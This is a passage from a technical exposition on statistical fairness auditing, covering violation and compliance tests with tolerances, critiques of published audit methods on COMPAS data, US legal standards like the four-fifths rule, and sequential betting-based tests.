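That guarantee protects a company whose model is fair but not the people affected by an unfair model, because the chance of wrongly issuing a certificate depends on the test's power. If a system approves 30% of one group and 20% of the other, a z-test with the same certification rule would certify it in about 20% of audits with 290 people per group, 63% with 100 and 79% with 50. A company that wants a certificate would therefore do best to supply as little data as possible. In the two invented audits, the system with an estimated gap of 10 points would receive the certificate and the one with a gap of 2 points would not. For internal audits, Singh and colleagues suggest swapping the null and alternative hypotheses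 so that the data have to provide evidence of fairness.

The procedure has a second problem when the auditor compares a group's rate with an estimated target. Tang and colleagues state in a theorem that the test remains valid when an estimate replaces the true target. Their proof treats the estimate's error as negligible, but that error shrinks no faster than the error in the group's own rate. Their certification simulations don't expose the problem because they use a target known to be zero.

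It does affect their analysis of COMPAS, which scores defendants for risk. They compared how often defendants with a score of 5 or more went on to reoffend, and found that the rate was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, with 95% confidence. In the data they used, released by the news organisation ProPublica, 1,369 of the 2,174 Black defendants with these scores reoffended (63.0%), as did 505 of the 854 white defendants (59.1%). Treating the 59.1% as exact gives an interval of 1.8 to 5.9 points, almost the same as theirs. But the white group is smaller, so it contributes most of the error. If there were no true difference between groups of these sizes, a test that ignored the error in the white group's rate would wrongly report one about 30% of the time.

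When the calculation includes the sampling error in both rates, the Wald interval runs from −0.03 to 7.7 points. The p-value of the z-test is 0.0504, so the auditor can no longer reject equality at the 5% level. Under the certification rule, correcting the mistake would turn a finding of unfairness into a certificate of fairness, even though the data are compatible with a gap of more than 7 points.

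## Testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance

An auditor who has chosen a tolerance can build it into the null hypothesis, which can state either that the gap is within the tolerance or that it exceeds it. A test on a small sample often fails to reject either null, so the first choice favours the organisation being audited and the second favours the people who may be harmed by the gap.

### Two opposite null hypotheses

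A *violation test* starts from the null hypothesis that the gap is within the tolerance $\tau$ ($|D| \le \tau$), so rejecting it shows that the gap is too large. A *compliance test* starts from the opposite null hypothesis, $|D| > \tau$, so rejecting it shows that the gap is acceptable. Statisticians call compliance testing *equivalence testing*, and drug regulators use it to check that the body absorbs a generic drug much as it absorbs the original.

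An audit keeps the null hypothesis unless the data are strong enough to reject it, so the choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. In a violation test, whoever alleges discrimination must show that the gap exceeds the tolerance, so the company is less likely to fail when data are scarce. In a compliance test, the company must show that the gap is within the tolerance, which it can't do without enough data.

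Showing that a gap exceeds a tolerance takes more data than showing that two rates differ. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and a system approves 30% of one group and 20% of the other. With 100 people per group, a test for a violation at the 5% significance level would detect it in about one audit out of five. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 915 people per group, compared with 290 for the test of equal rates, because only the 5 points beyond the tolerance count toward a violation.

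A company whose true approval rate is 30% for both groups also needs large samples to pass a compliance test. With fewer than about 455 people per group, it can't pass even if the two observed rates are identical. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 1,440 per group. If the true gap were 2 points, it would need about 2,800 per group for the same chance. If the true gap equals the tolerance, collecting more data won't help either side.

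### Three verdicts from one interval

The auditor can run both tests with a single confidence interval for the gap. As with the sum bound, the auditor reports a violation if the whole interval is beyond the tolerance, reports compliance if the whole interval is within it, and otherwise leaves the question undecided. This works with any valid interval. If the auditor reports a violation when the true gap is acceptable, the whole interval is beyond the tolerance and therefore misses the true gap. A 95% interval does that at most 5% of the time. The same limit applies to false verdicts of compliance.

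The limit is tighter if the interval's errors are split evenly between its two ends. Take the Wald interval for the difference at 90% confidence, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of $\hat D$. It lies within the tolerance when

$$\hat D + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \hat D - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -\tau,$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{\hat D - \tau}{\text{SE}} < -1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\hat D + \tau}{\text{SE}} > 1.645.$$

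These are two one-sided tests, one of the null hypothesis that $D$ is $\tau$ or more and the other of the null hypothesis that $D$ is $-\tau$ or less. Each has a type I error rate of 5%, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean and 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below it.

Using two 5% tests keeps the risk of a false compliance verdict at or below 5%, rather than 10%, because a gap can't be above $\tau$ and below $-\tau$ at the same time. If the true gap is 6 points and the tolerance is 5, a false verdict requires the test against $+5$ to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. The test against $-5$ must also reject, which can only make a false verdict rarer. A compliance test at the 5% level therefore matches a 90% interval, not a 95% one.

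For violations the risks do add, since an auditor reports one if the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance in either direction. But if the true gap is $+5$, the estimate has to fall far below $-5$ to cause a false alarm on the other side. With 100 people per group and rates near 30% and 20%, this second risk adds only 0.05 percentage points to the first risk of 5%. The addition is substantial only when the tolerance is much smaller than the standard error. At a tolerance of zero it is the full 5 points, which is why a two-sided test of equality at the 5% level uses 1.96.

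The sum bound can serve as a test in the same way. In the Census Income example, combining the ends of the two 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals gave a range of 14.5 to 23.8 points. The true gap is below the lower end only if the first group's rate is below its interval or the second group's rate is above its own, and each has a probability of at most 2.5%. Comparing the lower end with the tolerance is therefore a 5% violation test that needs no normal approximation.

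### A 5-point tolerance in three audits

The table gives the 90% Wald interval for the Census Income example and the two invented audits. Each p-value is for the null hypothesis named in its column.

| Positives | 90% interval | p, "within 5 points" | p, "outside 5 points" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 283 and 91 of 1,000 | 16.4 to 22.0 points | Below 0.0001 | Above 0.99 | Violation |
| 5,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.8 to 3.2 points | Above 0.99 | 0.00001 | Compliance |
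| 30 and 20 of 100 | 0.0 to 20.0 points | 0.21 | 0.79 | Undecided |

The small audit could not have shown compliance, whatever gap it estimated, because its interval is 20 points wide and the range from −5 to +5 is only 10. The interval could have been narrow enough only if the rates had been much closer to 0% or 100%.

### Estimating the rates under the tolerance

The pooled z-test doesn't work for a nonzero tolerance, because it estimates one common rate for both groups, and groups whose rates differ by the tolerance have no common rate. Suppose a system selects 5% of a group of 10,000 and 10% of a group of 100, and the auditor runs a one-sided 5% test of whether the small group's rate is more than 5 points higher. With the pooled test, the auditor would find a violation about 12% of the time, although the gap is exactly at the limit.

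The unpooled Wald test errs the other way here, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. When neither group has any positives, its estimated standard error is still zero, so compliance appears certain. This happens in 36% of samples with 20 people per group if the true rates are 5% and 0%.

*Score methods* avoid both problems. They calculate the standard error from the two rates that fit the data best among all pairs that differ by exactly the candidate gap $D_0$. Miettinen and Nurminen published such a method in 1985, and Farrington and Manning followed in 1990. It works like this:

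1. Set $D_0$ to the edge of the tolerance, for example 5 points.
2. Find the rates $\tilde p_1$ and $\tilde p_2$ that make the observed counts most likely, subject to $\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_2 = D_0$. Unless a rate is at 0% or 100%, they satisfy

$$\frac{x_1 - n_1\tilde p_1}{\tilde p_1(1-\tilde p_1)} + \frac{x_2 - n_2\tilde p_2}{\tilde p_2(1-\tilde p_2)} = 0.$$

Substituting $\tilde p_2 = \tilde p_1 - D_0$ turns this into a cubic equation in $\tilde p_1$, which has an explicit solution.

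3. Calculate the test statistic

$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 - D_0}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\tilde p_1(1-\tilde p_1)}{n_1} + \dfrac{\tilde p_2(1-\tilde p_2)}{n_2}}}$$

and compare it with 1.645 for a violation or −1.645 for compliance.

In the Census Income example, the observed rates are 28.3% and 9.1%. The best-fitting rates that are 5 points apart are 20.4% and 15.4%. They give a standard error of 1.71 points and a $z$ of 8.3, compared with 8.4 for the Wald test, so the choice of method makes no difference.

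The score test makes a difference in the harder cases. With groups of 10,000 and 100, it has a false-alarm rate of about 6%. With no positives among 20 people in each group, the constrained rates are 5% and 0% and $z$ is −1.03, so the auditor can't claim compliance. At a candidate gap of zero, the constrained rates are equal and the Farrington–Manning statistic becomes the ordinary pooled z-statistic. Miettinen and Nurminen's version is the same except that it multiplies the variance by $N/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the total number of people.

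### Certifying violations and screening for them

In 2026, Tang and colleagues proposed a procedure that issued a certificate of fairness when a test failed to reject zero disparity. In October of that year, Tang, Xie and Zhu replaced zero with a tolerance in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. They assume the auditor has named the harmful direction in advance, so the null hypothesis is that the disparity lies between zero and the tolerance.

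A test of whether a gap exceeds a tolerance can serve two purposes. In *violation certification*, the auditor makes a formal finding and wants few false accusations. In *sensitivity screening*, the auditor looks for early warnings and would rather investigate an acceptable system than miss a harmful one.

For certification, they compare how well the data fit the best-fitting acceptable disparity with how well they fit the best-fitting disparity of any size in the harmful direction. As in their earlier work, they measure fit by reweighting the observations. In large samples, the chance of a false accusation is 5% if the true disparity equals the tolerance and falls towards zero if it is smaller. The cutoff for the 5% test is 2.71, the square of 1.645, so in large samples the procedure agrees with the one-sided tests above.

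The new method's advantage is in small samples of skewed measurements. In a simulation with 26 groups of about 38 observations each, every group's disparity exceeded the tolerance of 0.25 by 0.10. With the same correction for testing many groups, the new method detected 60% of the violations and an ordinary t-test detected 28%.

The screening method is harder to defend. It pairs up the members of a group and calculates the difference and the sum of each pair's outcomes. The first part of the test statistic checks whether the differences average zero. The second part uses the sums and is included only if the estimated disparity is clearly above the tolerance. Because both members of a pair belong to the same group, their differences average zero whatever that group's disparity is. The first part therefore raises an alert 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to fairness.

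By the paper's formulas and with its published settings, the more powerful of the two screening versions has an alert rate of 5% for any disparity within the tolerance and 12.6% for one exactly at the tolerance. An auditor could get the same 12.6% from a plain one-sided test with a lower cutoff. For a disparity one standard error beyond the tolerance, the plain test would raise an alert in 44% of large samples and the screening method in 38%. The plain test's false-alert rate for disparities within the tolerance would also fall toward zero as the sample grew. Tang and colleagues compare their screening methods only with tests held to a 5% false-alarm rate, which makes the gain look larger than it is. In the simulation with 26 groups, the more powerful version detected 59% of disparities that exceeded the tolerance by 0.25 in normally distributed data, compared with 29% for the certification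 method. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening version wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the certification method.

In their analysis of the COMPAS data, the reoffending rate among defendants with high risk scores was at least 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, with 90% confidence. This bound certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3 points. They report the same two results at 95% confidence.

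However, they again treat the white defendants' rate as known. The paper now says this requires the error in the reference rate to be negligible, but the error in a rate based on 854 people isn't. When both groups' errors are included, the lower bound falls from 2.5 to 1.3 points at 90% confidence and from 2.1 to 0.6 at 95%. So a violation of the 1-point tolerance can no longer be certified at 95% confidence.

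Neither method can show compliance, since both start from the null hypothesis that the disparity is acceptable. The two one-sided tests fill that gap.

### A threshold for each city

In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed tolerance can serve every population when decisions depend on where people live. In November 2026, they proposed setting the tolerance by simulating a fair system in the population under audit.

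Their measure compares pairs of similarly qualified people who live in different areas, rather than two groups' rates. It counts the pairs in which only the person from the area with more members of the protected group gets the bad outcome, and gives more weight to pairs who are better matched or whose areas differ more. Chance alone produces some of these pairs, so a fair system scores above zero, much as the absolute gap does in small samples. The size of this excess depends on the city's geography.

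The calibration has four steps:

1. Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the regulator declares what a fair system may do. Outcomes may depend on qualifications and may also vary smoothly across the city, for example because of local labour markets. The regulator fixes how fine that variation may be.
2. The auditor fits this fair model to the city's own data.
3. The computer draws 499 new sets of outcomes from the fitted model and calculates the disparity score for each.
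4. The auditor flags the system if its real score would be among the highest 5% of the scores from the fair model.

In the simulations, each city had 800 residents, and outcomes clustered geographically for harmless reasons. When the auditor knew everyone's true qualifications and each area's true composition, a threshold from cities without such clustering flagged 21.0% of fair systems. Calibration reduced this to 6.2%. When the auditor had to estimate these quantities, calibration reduced the share of fair systems flagged from 9.2% to 3.4%, but it also reduced the share of unfair systems detected from 27.4% to 22.4%.

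Two of the simulated cities, chosen as illustrations, show why a single threshold does not work for every city. The borrowed threshold was 0.0441. In City A, a fair system scored 0.0468 and would have failed, although fair systems there can easily score up to 0.0508. In City B, an unfair system scored 0.0405 and would have passed, although fair systems there rarely score above 0.0396.

With 1,600 residents instead of 800, the borrowed threshold still wrongly flagged 17.8% of fair systems, because a larger sample doesn't change the chance alignment between a city's harmless clustering and where the protected group lives.

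The results are strong evidence against borrowing a cutoff for this kind of score. But a cutoff for statistical significance differs from a tolerance. Jafta and colleagues test for any unfairness beyond the declared fair model, so with enough data their method would also flag unfairness too small to matter. To build in a tolerance, an auditor could simulate a system with the largest acceptable unfairness instead of none.

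Their method also moves a value judgement into the first step, where the regulator decides how fine a geographical variation to allow. In simulations where the auditor knew the true qualifications and area composition, allowing somewhat finer variation reduced the share of unfair systems detected from 46.6% to 14.6%. A company that could influence this choice after seeing the data could often get the verdict it wanted.

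### Verdicts that change with the arithmetic

*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, November 2026) provides some support for the undecided verdict. Zhang and Chu ran the same trained models on the same records with different computer arithmetic. Companies often run models with less precise numbers to save time and memory. A small rounding error can push a person's score across the cutoff and change the decision about them, and enough changed decisions can change the gap.

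They used a tolerance of 5 points for most of their pass-fail verdicts and compared the estimated gap with it directly, ignoring sampling error. They then split 60 such verdicts by whether the 95% sampling interval contained 5 points:

| | Verdicts | Changed under less precise arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Interval contained the tolerance | 17 | 6 |
| Interval did not contain it | 43 | 0 |

All six changes were in audits that would have been undecided under the three-verdict rule at 95% confidence. Zhang and Chu thought of splitting the audits this way only after seeing the results, but they fixed the rule in advance for a second, larger language model. For that model, 2 of 5 verdicts changed when the interval contained the tolerance, and none of 15 changed when it didn't.

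In one audit of the larger model, which predicted who had a job, the gap between men and women was 5.67 points, so the model failed the 5-point tolerance. In a faster 8-bit format, the gap was 4.17 points and the model passed. The sampling interval for the original gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the data were insufficient to determine whether that gap exceeded 5. The 8-bit version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the original, the gap was 5.41 points and the model failed again.

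This is partly because a gap close to 5 points needs only a small change to cross the tolerance. The 17 verdicts closest to the tolerance also include all six changes, so the interval did no better than distance alone. A sampling interval accounts for chance in who was sampled, so it doesn't guarantee that a verdict will stay the same when a new number format changes the model's decisions. At another decision cutoff, a model failed with an interval from 6.5 to 8.1 points, but its 8-bit version passed.

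Zhang and Chu also ran compliance tests, using two one-sided 5% tests and a margin of 5 points. In one case, 8-bit arithmetic reversed a compliance verdict even though the original interval was entirely within the margin. Milder changes in precision, which left the stored model untouched, altered none of the verdicts in the planned tests, but in a later check with survey weights, one gap moved from 4.999 to 5.01 points, which turned a pass into a fail.

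### Two legal yardsticks

American employment law has two well-known numerical standards for comparing groups, and neither is a limit on the gap.

The *four-fifths rule* limits the ratio between two groups' selection rates. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). The rule therefore tolerates a gap of up to a fifth of the highest rate, which is 10 percentage points if that rate is 50% but only 1 point if it is 5%.

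The other standard comes from *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about the hiring of Black teachers. The Court wrote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" from the expected number would cast doubt on the hypothesis that hiring was race-neutral. This is a test of equality, and two standard deviations correspond roughly to the 5% level. The Court compared one hiring rate with a share of the labour market that it treated as known. Of the 405 teachers the district hired, 15 were Black. That was more than six standard deviations below the expected number if Black teachers made up 15.4% of the labour market, but less than two below if they made up 5.7%, and the parties disagreed about which figure was right. An auditor comparing two groups of applicants would use the two-proportion z-test instead.

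The standards disagree about the audit with 5,000 selections out of 10,000 in one group and 4,800 in the other. The ratio is 0.96, comfortably above four-fifths, and the data show compliance with a 5-point tolerance. Yet the difference is 2.8 standard deviations. Other data split the standards differently:

| Selected | Gap and 5-point verdict | Ratio and four-fifths rule | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
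| 5,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 2 points, compliance | 0.96, no adverse impact | 2.8 |
| 30 and 20 of 100 | 10 points, undecided | 0.67, adverse impact | 1.6 |
| 200 and 150 of 10,000 | 0.5 points, compliance | 0.75, adverse impact | 2.7 |

The last row describes a highly selective employer. A 5-point tolerance is useless there, because the employer could reject everyone in one group and still comply.

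The four-fifths rule has the same weakness as any comparison of an estimate with a limit, since the ratio is also an estimate. To test it, an auditor can check whether $p_2 - 0.8\,p_1$ is below zero, where $p_1$ is the higher rate. This is once more a difference between two estimates, with variance

$$\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2} + 0.64\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}.$$

The one-sided p-value is 0.23 for the audit with 30 and 20 selections and 0.27 for the one with 200 and 150. Neither audit shows that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

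The EEOC guidelines partly allow for this. Under them, a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, as in the audit of 100 people per group. A smaller difference may still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The 2-point gap in the large audit is statistically significant, but the guidelines don't define practical significance.

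### Legal status in 2026

The four-fifths rule is losing its official backing. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines containing the rule were "still in effect" but rested on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The office objected that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent, and so push them to make decisions based on race.

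The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the rules for federal hiring, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* dates the change to July 31 and describes the effect on private employers as limited. The EEOC sent its own withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that the withdrawal would not bind other agencies.

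Withdrawing the guidelines would leave Title VII unchanged. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into the statute in 1991, as the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges. An employee must first show that a particular practice "causes a disparate impact", and the statute sets no percentage threshold for this. The Office's opinion argues for a much narrower reading of these claims, but it does not bind courts.

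*Hazelwood* is a Supreme Court decision, so no agency can rescind it. It also treated statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, which is the use of statistics that the Justice Department still accepts. If the EEOC completes its withdrawal, the test of equality will therefore have firmer legal support than the limit on the ratio, although only the limit depends on how large the difference is.

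## Sequential tests and sampling until a bound decides

The tests so far require the auditor to fix the sample size in advance. But a lender's decisions arrive one at a time, and a testing tool can keep generating inputs, so an auditor would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Whether the error guarantee still holds depends on how the auditor decides when to stop.

### Stopping when the gap looks significant

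Suppose an auditor collects 100 decisions from each group and runs a two-proportion z-test at the 5% level. If the test doesn't reject equality, the auditor collects another 100 from each group and tests all the data again. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the auditor has several chances to raise one. In large samples, with equally spaced tests, the overall chance grows like this:

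| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm with a cutoff of 1.96 | Cutoff that keeps the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 24.8% | 2.67 |

An auditor who knows the number of tests in advance can use the cutoff in the last column, but no fixed cutoff works for an auditor who may go on testing indefinitely. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the estimate will eventually be more than any given number of standard errors from the true value. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fair coin. If someone recalculates a Hoeffding interval after every toss, each interval has its stated coverage, but one of them is certain to miss the true value eventually.

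More than 55% of the psychologists questioned in a 2012 survey admitted to adding data until the results looked good, according to *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021).

### Stopping when the margin is small enough

Zhang and Wang's TestSGD also checks its data after every new pair of inputs, but it stops when the sum of the two margins has fallen to 5 points, regardless of the observed gap. This is much safer, because a margin depends mainly on the sample size. With true rates of 40% and 30%, the sum reaches 5 points at about 1,380 inputs per group, and chance variation in the observed rates typically shifts that number by only about 20. In the Census Income example, about 840 inputs would be enough, so the tool almost always stops at its minimum of 1,000 and the sample size is effectively fixed.

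In 1965, the statisticians Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved a general result for averages, that coverage approaches the stated level as the chosen width shrinks if one keeps sampling until the estimated margin is below that width.

Chow and Robbins's rule adds $1/n$ to the estimated variance, which prevents it from stopping too early. TestSGD's rule doesn't have this term. Without its minimum sample size, the tool would always stop after the first pair and estimate a gap of either 0 or 100 points, because a single input gives an observed rate of 0% or 100% and a Wald margin of zero. A small minimum only partly fixes this. With 30 inputs and a true rate of 10%, about 4% of samples contain no positives, and in those cases the tool would treat the group's rate as exactly zero. With Chow and Robbins's extra term, the margin for a group with no positives is $1.96/n$, which takes 79 inputs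 to fall to 2.5 points.

TestSGD's minimum of 1,000 is large enough to make early stopping harmless at a width of 5 points. A sample of 1,000 with no positives rules out rates above about 0.4%. The tool may report a margin of zero, but its estimate will be well within 5 points of the truth.

### Wald's test for one rate

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* does let the auditor stop because the evidence looks strong. Suppose that a system is supposed to approve 10% of applicants, and the auditor wants to know whether it approves 15% instead. After $n$ decisions, $x$ of them approvals, the *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the data are at the two rates:

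$$L_n = \left(\frac{0.15}{0.10}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.85}{0.90}\right)^{n-x}$$

Every approval multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and every refusal by 0.944. The auditor chooses 15% if the ratio reaches an upper limit $A$, chooses 10% if it falls to a lower limit $B$, and otherwise looks at another decision.

The upper limit controls the type I error for a simple reason. Consider all the sequences of decisions that end with the auditor choosing 15%. Each is at least $A$ times as probable at a rate of 15% as at 10%. Adding up their probabilities gives

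$$\Pr(\text{choose } 15\% \mid 10\%) \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(\text{choose } 15\% \mid 15\%)}{A} \;\le\; \frac1A.$$

The time of stopping doesn't appear in this argument, so the auditor can look after every decision. The same reasoning with the two rates exchanged gives the lower limit. For a type I error of $\alpha$ and a power of $1-\beta$, Wald used the approximations

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

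With $\alpha$ at 5% and power at 80%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. Seven approvals in a row are enough to choose 15%, and 28 refusals in a row to choose 10%.

The test takes an average of about 156 decisions if the true rate is 15% and 123 if it is 10%, by Wald's formulas. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates takes about 250 in either case. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample size at either of the two specified rates.

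### Two unknown rates

A likelihood ratio compares two fully specified possibilities, but "the two groups have the same rate" doesn't specify the rate. Suppose the auditor guesses the rates and tests 20% in both groups against 30% in the first and 20% in the second. If the system actually approves 50% of both groups, it is fair, but the decisions in the first group push the ratio up because 50% is closer to 30% than to 20%. With limits of 16 and 0.21, the auditor would almost always find this fair system unfair, after about 20 people per group.

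Wald's pairing method avoids this problem by discarding every pair with matching results. Among the remaining pairs, the share in which the first group's member was approved is $q = \psi/(1+\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the odds ratio, and the auditor can apply the one-rate test to $q$. To detect a difference between rates of 30% and 20%, for instance, the auditor tests $q = 50\%$ against $q = 63.2\%$. The auditor draws about 143 pairs on average if the rates are 30% and 20%, and about 100 if both are 25%. A one-sided fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 230 people per group.

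However, this is a test of the odds ratio, so the same 10-point gap gives different values of $q$ at different levels:

| Rates | Odds ratio | Pairs with different results | Of these, first group approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1.49 | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| 30% and 20% | 1.71 | 38.0% | 63.2% |
| 15% and 5% | 3.35 | 18.5% | 77.0% |
| 11% and 1% | 12.24 | 11.8% | 92.4% |

This is harmless in a test of equality, but it rules out a tolerance stated in percentage points. A gap of 5 points gives an odds ratio of 1.22 if the rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, but 6.3 if they are 6% and 1%. The auditor would have to know the rates to choose which value of $q$ to test.

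### Betting against fairness

Chugg and colleagues describe a sequential audit as a game. An imaginary sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. Before each new pair of decisions, one from each group, she chooses a bet $\lambda_t$ between −1 and 1. Her wealth then changes to

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl[1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_{1,t} - Y_{2,t})\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A positive $\lambda_t$ is a bet that the system favours the first group, and a negative one that it favours the second. If she bets 0.5, her wealth grows by half when only the member of the first group gets approval and halves when only the member of the second does. It stays the same if the decisions match.

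If the two rates are equal, the expected value of $Y_{1,t} - Y_{2,t}$ is zero, so the sceptic's expected wealth after the next pair equals her present wealth, whatever she bets. A process with this property is a *martingale*. She may use all past decisions to choose her bet, but she has to choose it before she sees the next pair.

The error guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*, which for this game states that

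$$\Pr(K_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha.$$

If she stops playing as soon as her wealth reaches 20, her expected wealth in a fair game still can't exceed the 1 she started with, so the probability that she reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who rejects equality when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a type I error rate of at most 5%, even if he checks after every pair and never sets an end date.

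For yes-or-no decisions, Wald's pairing is a special case of this game. A pair with matching decisions leaves the sceptic's wealth unchanged, as if the pair had been discarded. If she always bets $\lambda = 2q - 1$, each of the other pairs multiplies her wealth by $2q$ or $2(1-q)$, which are the factors in Wald's likelihood ratio for $q$ against one half. For rates of 30% and 20%, this bet is 0.26.

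The game drops two of Wald's requirements. The sceptic doesn't have to specify the alternative, because she can learn how to bet as she goes. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm called the online Newton step, which starts with a bet of zero, shifts it in the direction that has been profitable and never stakes more than half. The outcomes also don't have to be yes or no, so the game works for risk scores between 0 and 1. But it has no lower limit at which the auditor accepts equality, so if the system is fair, the audit will usually run until the data or the money run out.

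Against an unfair system, the test rejects eventually with probability 1. Chugg and colleagues prove that the average number of pairs it needs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{D^2}\,\log\frac{1}{D^2\alpha}.$$

Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes somewhat more than four times as many pairs. The formula isn't suitable for planning a sample size, because the constants in the proof would give more than 100,000 pairs for a 10-point gap. With the best constant bet, a sceptic facing rates of 30% and 20% reaches a wealth of 20 after about 225 pairs on average. In the Census Income example, a sceptic who always staked half would reach it after about 50. A sceptic who has to learn what to bet would need more pairs in both cases.

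If the audit has to end without a rejection, Chugg and colleagues let the auditor draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and reject if the wealth is at least $U/\alpha$. With a final wealth of 8 and $\alpha$ at 5%, the auditor has a 40% chance of rejecting. This step preserves the error guarantee and adds power, but two auditors with identical data could reach opposite verdicts, which would be hard to defend in a formal finding.

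Decisions rarely arrive equally often for the two groups, so the sceptic waits until both have a new one before she bets. If one group has several by then, she bets with their average. The smaller group therefore limits how often she can bet. If it makes up 7% of applicants, she can bet about once every 14 applications.

### A tolerance in the payoff

Unlike Wald's pairing, the game can include a tolerance $\tau$ in percentage points. The sceptic splits her money between two games with the payoffs

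$$1 + \lambda_t(Y_{1,t} - Y_{2,t} - \tau) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \lambda_t(Y_{2,t} - Y_{1,t} - \tau).$$

The auditor's wealth tends to grow in the first game only if group 1's rate is more than $\tau$ above group 2's, and in the second only if group 2's rate is more than $\tau$ above group 1's. She reports a violation if her wealth in either game, starting from 1, reaches $2/\alpha$, or 40 for a 5% test. This is a violation test, so it can't show compliance. The average number of pairs now depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, because $D - \tau$ replaces $D$ in the formula for the stopping time.

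The published version contains a mistake. Chugg and colleagues let the algorithm choose bets between −½ and ½ here as well, but their proof that wealth doesn't grow on average when the gap is within the tolerance holds only for bets of zero or more. Suppose the true gap is zero, the tolerance is 5 points and the sceptic bets −0.5 in the first game. Her expected payoff per pair is $1 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 1.025$, so her wealth grows on average even though there is no gap. With approval rates of 25% in both groups, the best constant negative bet takes her wealth to 40 after about 1,100 pairs on average. The auditor would then report a gap of more than 5 points in a system with no gap. Restricting the bets to zero or more restores the guarantee.

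### Comparison with repeated permutation tests

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with two ways of using permutation tests on a stream of data. Both collect a batch, test, and collect another batch if the test doesn't reject. The first uses the same significance level every time. The second halves the level with each test, so the levels add up to at most $\alpha$, and by the union bound the overall false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ too.

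They ran these methods on a credit default dataset, where the equal opportunity gap between education groups was 3.4 percentage points, and on US census data, where the equal opportunity gap between people with and without a vision difficulty was 9 points. To measure false alarms, they made a fair version of each model by adding the gap to the predictions for the group with the lower average. They ran each test 300 times on the fair version and 300 times on the unfair one.

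Without a correction, the permutation tests had far too many false alarms. They occasionally detected the unfair model sooner than betting did, but only at settings where they also flagged the fair model more than half the time. The corrected tests kept their false alarms down but were slower than betting. In another experiment, the model was fair for the first 400 time steps and unfair afterwards. Even the corrected tests had false-alarm rates above 10% in quite a few cases, although the highest significance level used was 10%. Permutation tests shuffle the data, which assumes that its order doesn't matter. The betting test only needs the two groups' rates to be equal at each step, so the common rate can drift.

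The results are a good argument against uncorrected testing, but the corrected tests were a weak comparison. Halving the level at each test reduces it from 5% to 0.005% by the tenth, which requires a difference of about 4.1 standard errors. An auditor who had planned ten equally spaced tests could have used a cutoff of 2.56 standard errors at every test. Chugg and colleagues deliberately left out other sequential methods because they wanted to persuade fairness researchers to give up fixed-sample tests. Their experiments therefore didn't compare betting with a well-designed series of planned tests.

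### Using the pairs that match

Wald's test and the betting game both ignore pairs with matching decisions. Such pairs carry a little information, and Turner and colleagues found a way to use it. They use *E-variables*, which are never negative and have an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The sceptic's payoff is one example. Ville's inequality applies to the running product of E-variables from successive batches, so the auditor can again reject when the product reaches $1/\alpha$.

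For one person from each group, their construction is as follows. Choose two rates that represent the suspected disparity, such as 30% and 20%, and take their average, 25%. Divide the probability of the first person's result at 30% by its probability at 25%. Do the same for the second person with 20% and 25%, and multiply the two ratios:

| First person | Second person | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | 1.28 |
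| Refused | Approved | 0.747 |
| Approved | Approved | 0.96 |
| Refused | Refused | 0.996 |

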